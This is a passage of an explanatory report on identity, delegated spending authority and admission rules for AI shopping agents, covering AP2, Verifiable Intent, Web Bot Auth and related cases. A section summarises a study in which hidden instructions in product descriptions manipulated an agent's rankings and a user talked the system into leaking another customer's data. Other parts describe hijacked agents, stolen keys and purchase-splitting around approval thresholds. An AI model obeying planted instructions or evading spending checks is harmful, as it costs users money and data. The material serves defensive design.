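| DIDs with credentials | The issuers, and whatever system stores the DID document | The seller sees the credentials that the agent shows; the DID document may be public | About 88 cents to register in the AgentDID test; less if the document sits in an ordinary database | When the seller next fetches the status list |
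| ERC-8004 registry | The registered owner, since nobody has checked the claims | Everyone sees every entry and rating, permanently | A blockchain fee | Only when the owner acts |

In the market report example, certificates would suit the database company and the model provider if they already know the agent's operator. Credentials would suit the translator, which has never met the research agent, as long as both trust the same issuer. The registry can help an agent find a translator, but it gives little reason to trust one. Using a new DID with every seller protects an agent's privacy but prevents it from carrying a good record from one seller to the next.

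### Making identities costly or unique

None of these methods limits how many identities one party can hold. Sporny and colleagues see a benefit in letting people have as many DIDs as they want, to keep parts of their lives separate. But when new names are cheap, a party with a bad reputation can start over under another one. Registration fees help a little. Under the rule from the previous section, with a discount factor of 0.9, an 88-cent fee deters a seller from cheating if it would gain no more than 79 cents.

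A refundable deposit burdens honest agents less than a fee of the same size. At 5 percent annual interest, tying up a $5.56 deposit for a month costs about 2 cents. But a deposit deters only cheating that somebody can detect and prove. An operator who uses a hundred identities to praise their own translator gets all hundred deposits back unless someone notices.

Proof of personhood directly limits how many identities a person can have. A person shows that they are a human who has not registered before, without revealing who they are. Chan and colleagues note that this identifies a unique human and not an AI system, so an agent market could use it only indirectly. Each person would vouch for their own agents, and the market would count ratings or free allowances per person, however many agents they ran. As with Friedman and Resnick's one name per person, somebody must make sure that nobody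 registers twice. People could also lend or sell their proof. Companies, which may run most of the agents, would need a different rule.

Vendors also sell checks on an agent's principal. They call these "know your agent", after banks' know-your-customer checks, and Otsuka and colleagues mention one such product from a company called Vouched. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) divides the work into authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to the agent. The second step is new. A passport check cannot show which software the holder runs, so the person must also sign for the agent's key. Sellers don't need to learn the person's name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it if the agent does harm, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

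Such a check is only as reliable as the checker is diligent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified the privacy policies of websites, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A careless know-your-agent service could attract dishonest operators in the same way, because they have the most to gain from certification.

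### How a valid identity can mislead

Software is easy to copy, so one key can end up in many places. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9 percent treat agents as separate identities. If ten copies of the research agent share a key and one of them floods the database with requests, the company cannot tell which copy is at fault, and blocking the key stops all ten. Giving each process its own certificate solves this for a careful operator. But an operator can still choose to let copies share a key, and Otsuka and colleagues see no way to prevent this without tying the key to a piece of hardware.

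Someone who steals an agent's key passes the same checks as the agent, because the checks test only possession of the key. Short-lived certificates limit how long the thief can use the key, and AgentDID's separate administrative key lets the owner replace the stolen one. The owner may also need to revoke the agent's credentials, which is a separate step.

The key can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. An operator could earn credentials and ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. A developer pointed out in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum that the agent's signature does not cover the language model it uses. Even an honest description can go out of date. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes the model's testing and risks. AgentDID's watermark test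 would catch a switch only if the issuer repeated the test.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) makes an agent's code part of its identity. The agent supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the registered code, and a biometric check ties it to its operator. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* binds an agent's decentralized identifier (DID) to fingerprints of its software, traces of its behaviour and the authority its principal gave it. These proposals make it harder to replace an agent's software secretly, but they cannot guarantee good behaviour, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and a malicious instruction in a web page can redirect an agent without changing its code.

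Someone can copy a respected translator's Agent Card, change the web address and publish it. A digital signature exposes the change only if the buyer knows whose signature to expect. A genuine card can also contain false claims. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis in which the security firm Trustwave showed that a malicious agent could win most of the work by misrepresenting its abilities in its card, while passing every identity check.

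Some agents pass authentication even though the seller can't find their owner. The Model Context Protocol has relied on a procedure that lets any software register with a service and receive credentials immediately. South calls this a critical flaw because it produces large numbers of anonymous clients. But when an agent logs in as its user, the seller knows who the user is and can't tell whether the person or the software placed an order. South recommends that agents identify themselves separately from their users and prove that they act on their users' behalf.

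### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is adapting existing methods to agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, starts from the view that agents are software. Its July 2026 version combines workload identity with OAuth and defines no new protocol. The March version called permanent API keys "an antipattern for agent identity", according to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a summary by SecureW2, a company in the certificate business.

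When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft in April, its security sections were still unwritten. By 9 September the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted it under a new name, though it is still a draft. The group's format for workload credentials, on which the draft builds, had reached the IETF's last call, a final round of comments, in July. Other IETF participants were discussing how agents should find one another.

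The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November. Otsuka and colleagues found that the concept paper named five areas to work on but gave no guidance on implementation.

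The OpenID Foundation's main contribution is South's white paper, which is an agenda rather than a specification. South warns that vendors may each build their own identity system for agents, forcing developers to connect to each one separately. Otsuka and colleagues already see this fragmentation in the products on sale, which use incompatible credential formats and recognise different authorities.

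The W3C made its status list for credentials a full standard in May 2025, but version 1.1 of its DID standard was still a candidate in March 2026. Version 1.1 cannot advance until a companion document on looking up DIDs has passed its own tests. PPC Land reported in *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026) that the companion document became a candidate on 6 August. It needs two independent implementations of every feature before it can become a standard.

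## Giving an agent limited authority to spend

Even after the database company identifies the research agent, it does not know whether the user allowed the agent to buy anything. The quickest way for the user to allow purchases is to give the agent a card number or an account password and write "spend no more than 20 dollars" in the instructions. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) object in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that the limit then depends entirely on the language model. The model may misread the instruction or follow a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants for the model to read as an instruction. The card works at any shop, and the payment does not show the bank or the seller the 20-dollar limit. A password gives even more access, because anyone who has it can usually change the account's settings too, and the user can revoke it only by changing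 it everywhere it is used.

A spending limit that the seller can't see may not legally protect the user either. South and colleagues explain that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that an outsider reasonably believed the agent had authority to perform, even if the principal never granted that authority. It is uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents. A seller who could have checked the limit before the sale would find it much harder to claim they reasonably believed the agent was authorized to exceed it.

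### Tokens that limit access and expire

OAuth 2.0 already lets people give software partial access to an account without sharing a password. In South and colleagues' example, a traveller wants an online calendar to read flight times from an airline. The traveller logs in at the airline and approves the request. The airline then issues the calendar a token, a string that the calendar sends each time it asks for data. The token has a scope, a list of what it permits, so the airline will share the itinerary but refuse to cancel a flight. The token also expires, and the traveller can revoke it without changing the password.

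The research agent's user could likewise approve a token at the database company for up to 8 dollars of queries over the next two hours. The company would enforce the limit, so a hijacked agent could not exceed it. The company would have to write the code that tracks spending, since OAuth only delivers the scope.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth assumes that a person is there to consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to one piece of software. Agents break both assumptions. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the user's token or to give it an API key with broad permissions. Some products keep the credentials in a vault and give the agent only a handle, a reference that works only with that vault. A hijacked agent then cannot leak the credentials, but it can still ask the vault to use them.

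South and colleagues propose extending OAuth with a delegation token that the user signs. This token states what the agent may do and until when, and it refers to two other tokens, one from the user's login provider that identifies the user and one that describes the agent. The database company can use the three tokens to verify that this agent acts for this user within these limits. However, the user may have to approve the agent separately at each service, much like setting up a new email program, and the login provider can see which services the agent visits, which reduces the user's privacy.

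The limits also have to be precise. People state them in ordinary language, which South and colleagues consider too vague to enforce on its own. They suggest that a language model translate the user's sentence into exact rules, that the user review the rules, and that ordinary software enforce them. A user who skims may miss a mistranslation, and the risk grows with the length of the rules. But the model then has to interpret the limits correctly only once, when the user can check the result, instead of at every purchase.

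### Passing on less than one has

If the research agent lets the translator look up terms in the database, it should pass on only the authority that sub-task needs, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* requires. For example, it might let the translator spend up to 1 dollar, enough for 250 queries, at this database only and until the translation is due. A draft that individuals submitted to the IETF applies this principle to tokens by requiring every delegated token to grant strictly less authority than the one it came from. The original token also limits how many times its holders may delegate further. The database company would check each token in turn, starting from the user's approval, and refuse the request if any token permits more than the step before it.

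This rule does not limit the total an agent grants. With 20 dollars to spend, the research agent could hire three translators and let each spend 10. Every grant is narrower than the original, but together they come to 30 dollars. To prevent this, the research agent could subtract each grant from its own allowance, which would leave nothing for a third translator. Money that a translator does not use would then stay locked until its grant expires. Alternatively, somebody could keep a shared count of spending and update it at every purchase.

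When agents belong to different organisations, one company's software may also be unable to interpret another company's rules. In South and colleagues' example, a project-management agent named Alice asks an accounting agent named Bob for financial data and describes her limits in plain English. Bob replies with the exact permissions he understands her to mean, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and Alice or her user approves them before the work starts. This exposes misunderstandings early and gives both sides a record. Alice still has to trust Bob's organisation to apply the limits.

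Proposals exist for chains of agents that pass on authority to spend, but when Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026, they found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a three-agent chain trace that authority back to a person.

### How AP2 authorises a purchase

Google's payment protocol, AP2, applies the same idea to buying things. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, came out when Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. Suppose the database company uses AP2 to sell the 2,000 queries as a single pack for 8 dollars. It can't sell them individually because AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines amounts in whole cents, and one query costs 0.4 cents.

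AP2 divides the work among five roles. The research agent is the Shopping Agent. The user's wallet app is the Credential Provider, which holds the payment details and releases them for approved purchases. The database company is the Merchant, and the firm that handles its payments is the Merchant Payment Processor. The Trusted Surface is the screen, perhaps on the user's phone, where the user sees and approves what they are about to sign. One company may play several roles. Language models may handle communication for the other roles, but the Trusted Surface must be deterministic code, which always treats the same input the same way. Otherwise, a hijacked model there could show the user one purchase and get a signature for another.

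The user gives approval through two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the database company. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and goes to the wallet and the payment processor. The wallet therefore does not need to see the order, and the seller does not need to see the payment conditions. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate* page, both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, which is the seller's signed list of goods and prices. This prevents anyone from attaching a payment approved for the query pack to a different order.

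If the user is present, the purchase goes as follows.

1. The research agent asks for the query pack, and the database company returns a signed checkout with the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. The Trusted Surface displays them, the user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface signs.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet. The wallet verifies it and returns a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that is limited to this purchase.
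4. The agent sends the payment token and the Checkout Mandate to the database company, which verifies the signature and compares the hash with its own latest checkout.
5. The payment processor verifies that the payment token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.
6. The processor and the database company return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

These mandates are closed, meaning that each covers one particular purchase. A user who wants the agent to buy something later, such as a pair of shoes once the price drops below 100 dollars, instead signs open mandates, which contain conditions that the future purchase must meet. Before the user signs, the agent has to restate its interpretation of what it should buy.

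The Trusted Surface also writes the agent's public key into the open mandates. When the agent finds a purchase that fits, its software signs closed mandates with the matching private key and includes in each one the hash of the open mandate it relies on. Someone who steals only the open mandates cannot use them without the private key. In the sample on the AP2 page, the open Payment Mandate allows one shop to receive up to 200 dollars within an hour, and the agent closes it 13 seconds later with a purchase for 199 dollars.

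| Party | What it checks when the user is present | What it also checks when the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet, and the card network if there is one | The Payment Mandate carries a valid signature for the user and names this checkout | The user's open mandate names the key that the agent signed with, and the amount, payee and other terms meet its conditions |
| Database company | The Checkout Mandate carries a valid signature and matches the latest checkout | The order meets every condition in the open Checkout Mandate |
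| Payment processor | The payment token belongs to this checkout | The payment also refers to the right open Checkout Mandate |
| User | The exact goods and price | Only the conditions, in advance |

AP2's *Agent Authorization* page requires any party checking a mandate to treat a condition it does not recognise as unmet. That party can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. The mandate can hide entries behind hashes, so a seller does not have to see every condition. If a mandate lists three permitted sellers, the agent reveals only the entry for the seller it is dealing with, and that seller does not learn which competitors the user also permitted.

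A seller also needs a reason to believe that the signature represents the user's consent. One option is a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, gave the user beforehand. The other is a signature that the agent's provider makes after asking the user for approval on its own screen. The second option needs no advance credential, but the seller has only the provider's word that the user agreed and must decide which providers to trust. AP2 prohibits these providers from letting the agent access the signing key.

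An agent could also try to place an order without a mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for exchanging carts and orders that AP2 is designed to work with, requires the shop to refuse such orders once the shop and the agent's platform have both declared support for AP2 mandates.

### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification (version 0.1) developed with Google, defines a chain of signed records in the same credential format as AP2. The card issuer first signs a credential that ties the user to a card. This credential lasts about a year, according to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol website. The user then signs the conditions for the agent, and the agent signs a record of the specific purchase, which is valid for about five minutes.

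AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2 as the way parties define and communicate consent and Verifiable Intent as the way they prove it, but AP2's mandates are already signed evidence, and AP2 can also start from an issuer's credential. Verifiable Intent adds most when the seller would otherwise depend on the agent's provider. Its chain begins with the bank that issued the card, so the bank, the card network and the seller can each verify the user's permission without seeing anyone's private logs. It also works without AP2, and Mastercard intends it to work on other payment networks.

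Its conditions resemble AP2's. According to another individual's draft at the IETF, they cover which merchants and items the agent may choose, whom it may pay, and how much. That draft proposes adding conditions about the environment in which the agent acts.

### Who keeps the running total

Suppose the user wants to spend at most 20 dollars in total and signs an open Payment Mandate with a cap of 10 dollars per purchase. The agent buys three query packs at 8 dollars each. Each purchase passes because it is under the cap, and the user has spent 24 dollars.

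AP2 limits the total with a separate condition called Budget, which goes together with a condition that lets the agent use the mandate repeatedly. With a budget of 20 dollars, two packs at 8 dollars each bring the total to 16. A third would bring it to 24, so whoever does the check has to refuse it. They can do so only if somebody has recorded the first two purchases. The signature cannot contain that record, because the user signs before any of the purchases takes place. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, an individual draft at the IETF, makes the same point about signed tokens in general.

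The AP2 page explains how to calculate the total but does not say which of the checking parties keeps it. The wallet is the best candidate, because every Payment Mandate has to pass through it before the wallet releases a payment token. A seller knows only about its own sales, so if the agent bought from three sellers, each would see a single 8-dollar purchase that was within the limit. The agent has a record of every purchase, but it is the party the limit is meant to restrain. Even a wallet records only part of the spending if the user lets the agent pay from two of them, since each could approve 20 dollars and the agent could spend 40.

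Simultaneous requests can also break a spending limit. Suppose the agent has spent 8 dollars, and two copies of it each request another 8 at the same moment. If the wallet reads the old total for both requests before recording either, each appears to bring the total to 16, and both pass, although together they bring it to 24. The wallet therefore has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. It also needs a rule for payments that time out without a known outcome. Releasing the reserved money may let the agent overspend, while holding it may prevent the agent from spending money it still has. Schrock's draft, dated September 2026, deals with retries and unknown outcomes.

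In its documentation, the payment company Dakota tells developers to respect both the limit for each payee and the limit for the agent as a whole, since software that reads only the payee limits would schedule payments that exceed the agent's overall limit. Dakota also counts payments that are scheduled but not yet made against the limits for the period in which they fall due.

The user could avoid needing a running total by signing three mandates for one purchase each: 8 dollars for the database, 4 for the model provider and 8 for a translation, or 20 in all. The translation mandate has to leave the payee open because the user does not yet know who the translator will be. Moving 20 dollars into a separate account for the agent is even simpler, because the agent cannot spend more than the balance, although a thief who takes over the agent gets whatever is left.

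A single-purchase mandate works only if nobody can use it twice. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless a signed receipt shows that the previous attempt failed. However, under AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, wallets, card networks and payment processors may reject a repeated mandate but don't have to. The same page makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the language model, responsible for following the rule, though elsewhere it says to treat the model as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests a better approach, in which deterministic code inspects each closed mandate before using the agent's private key.

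Agent wallets should probably make the optional check compulsory. It is not difficult, since every closed mandate contains the hash of the open one, and the wallet can look for a hash it has seen before. The check does need an exception for mandates that permit repeated use, which AP2's general rule against reuse does not mention.

Companies also need to agree on the units of a spending cap. The AP2 page defines the cap per purchase in whole cents, but one of its samples gives the cap as 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. If one company writes a 10-dollar cap as 1000 and another reads the number as dollars, the second company will allow a purchase of 1,000 dollars.

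### A test of AP2 with prompt injection

All of these checks begin after the agent has decided what to buy. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether an attacker could influence the decision itself. They built a shopping system on an earlier version of AP2, whose mandates had different names, and used the mode in which the user is present. The system had four agents, one each for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credentials provider, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The task was always to find basketball shoes for outdoor use, and all the data were synthetic.

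In one attack, a dishonest merchant hid instructions in a product description to raise the product's ranking. The product ranked first in all ten trials with the attack, whereas no irrelevant product ranked first in ten trials without it. In six of the attacked trials, the result clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so its ranking is harder to attribute to the attack.

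In the other attack, a dishonest user tried to talk the system into revealing another customer's stored data. This worked in two of ten trials, and in three more the system partly attempted to fetch the data. In a typical failure, the system accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else without verifying it.

With only ten trials per condition, the measured success rates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval is 69 to 100 percent for ten successes out of ten, and about 3 to 56 percent for two out of ten. The study covers one model and one shopping request, and it measured where a product ranked without testing whether real people would have approved the purchase. Debi and colleagues wrote the attacks by hand and did not test any defences, so a more determined attacker might succeed more often, and attacks on a better-protected system might succeed less often. Still, the first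 result is strong enough to show that the signatures did not protect against a manipulated ranking, and nothing in AP2's design suggests they would.

The data theft is more a fault in the test system than in the protocol, because the system let a language model decide whose records to return. Version 0.2 of AP2 requires parties to do validation in deterministic code, even where a language model handles the conversation. A developer who follows this rule would tie each request for payment data to the logged-in account, whatever the customer writes.

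### A valid signature on a bad purchase

A signature cannot prove that a purchase serves what the user wanted. Suppose the user allows up to 10 dollars for market data, and a hidden instruction leads the agent to buy outdated data for 9.99 dollars. The seller's checkout is genuine, the agent's key is the right one, and the price is under the cap, so every party in the table above approves the purchase.

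According to its security page, AP2 is designed on the assumption that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and it relies on the mandate's conditions to limit the worst case. This protects individual users, since a mandate for 10 dollars can cost them no more than 10 dollars if the wallet prevents reuse. But an attacker can still collect much more, because one hidden instruction reaches every agent that reads a web page containing it. If 10,000 agents each lose 8 dollars, the attacker collects 80,000 dollars. A spending limit also does not prevent data theft.

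Tighter conditions reduce the loss, and deterministic code can enforce them reliably, but only when it can measure what they restrict. One task in the AP2 documentation is to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. Code can check the number of tickets and the price, but it can enforce "close to the main stage" only after somebody turns it into a list of acceptable seats or a new type of condition with an exact evaluation procedure. In another sample, the mandate specifies a particular shoe in a particular size. An attacker can manipulate almost nothing in that purchase, but the user has already made nearly all the choices, and they wanted an agent partly to avoid making them.

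Approval by a person is the remaining defence, and it works best for a few large purchases. South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. They would let fixed rules settle ordinary cases and ask the user about unusual or sensitive ones. A threshold on price alone is easy to get around. If the agent must ask about anything over 5 dollars, it can make four purchases of 4.99 without asking and spend 19.96 of its 20-dollar budget. Approval also comes late, so the user sees the item the agent picked, perhaps at a price that looks fair, but not the better offers that a manipulated ranking hid.

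Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside text for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and using software that the model cannot influence to check its requests for sensitive data. The filter might have helped with the shoes, but the signatures will still certify some of the attacks it misses. The independent check deals more directly with the leak of customer data, because there is a definite answer to whether a record belongs to the logged-in customer, but not to whether a pair of shoes suits them.

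### What AP2 leaves out, and the work at FIDO

AP2 v0.2 describes delegation from one shopping agent to another as conceptually possible but does not cover it. The research agent can therefore buy a translation under a mandate, but it has no standard way to give the translator a smaller mandate for database queries. Developers who need this must write their own code to narrow the mandate and keep the shared count.

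AP2 also doesn't specify how a seller should identify the agent, because mandates are meant to constrain agents that nobody has reason to trust. A shop that wants to deal only with known agents has to identify them through the commerce protocol, using credentials like those *AgentDID* provides. AP2 leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants, which is the step that prompt injection targets.

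A closed Payment Mandate is awkward for purchases with an unknown final price because it has to state an amount. The model provider, for instance, can only calculate its charge after counting the text. The agent could buy a fixed amount of credit first, or pay in several instalments under one budget.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys (key pairs that replace passwords), has taken over the standardisation. On 28 April 2026 it announced a working group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The group is working on how users can give agents instructions securely and how services can tell an authorised agent from an impostor. The Alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing the specifications for purchases, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

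The FIDO Alliance promised progress reports but set no date for a specification. Kaushik's article on the two contributions explains how they fit together and what the Alliance hopes to achieve, chiefly a way to express consent that is the same across payment companies. The article is for a general audience and contains no new technical rules, so developers still have to consult AP2's documentation and Mastercard's draft, and should expect both to change as the working groups revise them.

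## Deciding which agents to serve

A mandate limits what the research agent may buy, but it does not oblige the database company to sell. The company gets requests all day from customers' agents, from scrapers that copy a site's content in bulk, and from fraudsters testing stolen card numbers. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), a specification for agents that shop, lists what a seller needs to know: whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a particular authenticated user, and whether that user ordered this purchase.

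Websites have mostly told programs apart by internet address and by the User-Agent, a line of text in which a program names itself. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* why both methods work badly. Any program can copy another's User-Agent. An agent on a rented cloud machine uses an address that belongs to the cloud company, which may have recently rented it to someone else. An agent could instead share a password with each website, but no agent maker can arrange that with every site, and the password becomes harder to protect and replace as more sites hold it.

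### Checking a signed request

HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, lets software sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth applies it to automated traffic. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google are writing the Web Bot Auth specification for an IETF working group. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, so it would do much of the signature checking.

The agent signs at least the name of the website it is contacting, the web address where it publishes its public keys, the signature's start and expiry times, and a hash that identifies the key it used. The database company then makes four checks.

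1. It fetches the list of keys from the agent's address, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It finds the key that matches the hash in the request.
3. It confirms that the signature has not expired.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature against the key.

The company can now recognise a returning agent without opening an account for it. The agent can also change keys without losing its history, because its identifier is the address, not the key.

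The database company has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it stores only the keys, an attacker can first visit under its own address, so that the database company learns its key, and then sign with that key while giving a well-known company's address. The database company already has the key, so it finds the signature valid and blames the well-known company for whatever the attacker does next. The well-known company can't stop this by changing its keys, because the database company never checks the keys it lists.

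A genuine signature can also be copied. If it covers only the website's name, anyone who obtains it can attach it to a different request until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Signing the page address and a hash of the request's content prevents this reuse, but the company would still accept an exact copy of the request. To catch copies, the agent adds a nonce, a random value it never reuses, and the company rejects any nonce it has seen before.

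The company must store each nonce until its signature expires. At 100 signed requests a second, that means 360,000 nonces if signatures last an hour and 8.64 million if they last a day. Under Meunier and Major's September draft, each site decides whether to require nonces. As with *AgentDID*, the company could check once and remember the result. Here it would do so by issuing a short-lived session token, which a thief could steal.

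Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key. The agent's operator can remove the key from the published list, but sellers accept it until they next fetch the list. In Meunier and Major's sample, a seller may keep its copy of the list for a day.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The signature does not reveal who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the purchase. A scraper can also sign its requests, and it can set up a new address if a site blocks it. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. They also advise against keys that identify individuals, so the user's name is normally missing.

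The company does gain a reliable label, so it can allow each address ten queries a second or block one that copies the whole database. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that agents also publish their purpose and expected request rate. The company can check the stated rate against the requests it receives, though an agent can still lie about its purpose.

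Most web requests, from people and programs alike, carry no signature, so a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. Meunier and Major also want sites to distinguish an invalid signature from one they could not check. If sites treated the two alike, a failure at one agent maker's key server could shut its agents out of many shops at once.

### What Visa's protocol adds

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth. Agents must register, and each card network initially keeps its own directory of their keys. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes Visa's directory as a registry of approved agents. A shop that finds an agent's key there therefore knows that Visa has accepted the agent, which it could not learn from a key on the agent's own website.

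The agent's signature also covers whether it is browsing or paying. The agent may send data that helps the shop recognise the customer, which can include an email address, phone number or loyalty number if the customer consents. Shops can leave the checking to Cloudflare. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Cloudflare employees Lohe and Allen, lists seven steps. Most match the checks above, but two are stricter, requiring every request to have a fresh nonce and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

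The tag rules are not yet fully compatible. Web Bot Auth requires the tag "web-bot-auth" and lets sites discard signatures with any other, while Lohe and Allen expect "agent-browser-auth" or "agent-payer-auth". Their sample browsing request carries "web-bot-auth", so it would fail their fifth verification step. An agent can attach two signatures to a request, one for each rule, but developers should test this before relying on it.

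On its own, the signature shows that an approved agent claims to act for a user. Visa also describes it as proof that the agent has the user's permission, but the agent signs with its own key, so a hijacked agent could still produce a valid signature. A mandate signed by the user is better evidence of permission.

### Four policies and their costs

Whether to admit an unknown agent depends on how much the seller earns from honest buyers and loses to dishonest ones. Let m be the profit on an honest order, L the loss on a fraudulent one, and p the share of orders that are fraudulent. Admitting everyone pays when (1 − p)m > pL, or

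p < m/(m + L).

Suppose a shop pays 90 dollars for shoes it sells for 100. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent order, the shop loses the shoes and, say, a 15-dollar fee. With m = 10 and L = 105, the shop can tolerate fraud in up to 8.7 percent of orders. The database company's 8-dollar query pack costs almost nothing to supply, so with the same fee the company can tolerate about 35 percent. If it collects an irreversible payment before answering, it faces no payment disputes and mainly needs to keep its servers from overloading.

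The table shows how four policies might work out for the shoe shop if agents send it 90 honest orders and 10 fraudulent ones. The number of orders each policy admits is made up for illustration.

| Policy | Honest orders admitted | Fraudulent orders admitted | Profit | Whom the shop depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all | 90 | 10 | −$150 | Nobody |
| Admit registered agents | 60 | 1 | $495 | Whoever keeps the registry |
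| Require a named principal | 40 | 0 | $400 | Whoever verifies the names |
| Refuse all agents | 0 | 0 | $0 | Nobody, if it can detect them |

The result for registered agents depends on how many honest agents register. If only 10 of the 90 honest orders came from registered agents, and one fraudulent order still got through, the shop would lose 5 dollars and do better to refuse them. A shop that requires a name also loses buyers who value privacy or whose agents can't supply one. Refusing all agents works less well in practice than in the table, because a fraudster's software can pose as a person while honest agents identify themselves and get blocked.

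Lohe and Allen plan a Cloudflare setting that would let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other defences against bots. This would be convenient, but it would give the card networks considerable power over which agents can shop. They could charge for entry, and small developers might struggle to get in. One bad approval would also let a dishonest agent into every shop that uses the setting. In an earlier draft from June 2026, Meunier and Major noted the same problem with public lists of keys, since somebody has to decide who gets on them. A shop can reduce its dependence on the card networks by accepting several registries and keeping its own record of agents that have paid reliably.

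### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US court case about refusing to serve agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's Assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's account. The browser runs on the user's computer, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised its Comet browser as a human user, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

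On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and found strong evidence that Perplexity had continued without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

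On 4 August a panel of three judges cancelled the injunction. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the panel reasoned that "whoever" means a person and the Assistant is only a tool, so it is the user who enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason.

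Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The panel had already sent the case back to the district court, so there is no final judgment.

The ruling does not establish a general right to send agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court decided the question for the first time and on the facts presented. One of those facts was that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. A court could rule differently if the research agent runs on its operator's servers and contacts the database directly. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and the court did not order it to serve anyone.

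### Banks that refuse agents

In October 2026 several large banks barred their customers' agents from online banking. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that US banks had detected agents in customer accounts, and that some had attempted transactions that violated bank policy. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) names JPMorgan Chase as one of the banks restricting agents.

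The evidence is strongest for two Canadian banks, RBC and BMO, which confirmed their policies to The Canadian Press on 28 October in a report published by BNN Bloomberg as *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). RBC blocks third-party personal agents from direct access to its logged-in services and acknowledged that this may disappoint a small share of clients. BMO does not let agents use its digital services or carry out transactions. TD had not yet replied. The next day, *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (Lagerquist, 2026) listed TD and CIBC among the banks blocking agents such as Meta's Muse assistant.

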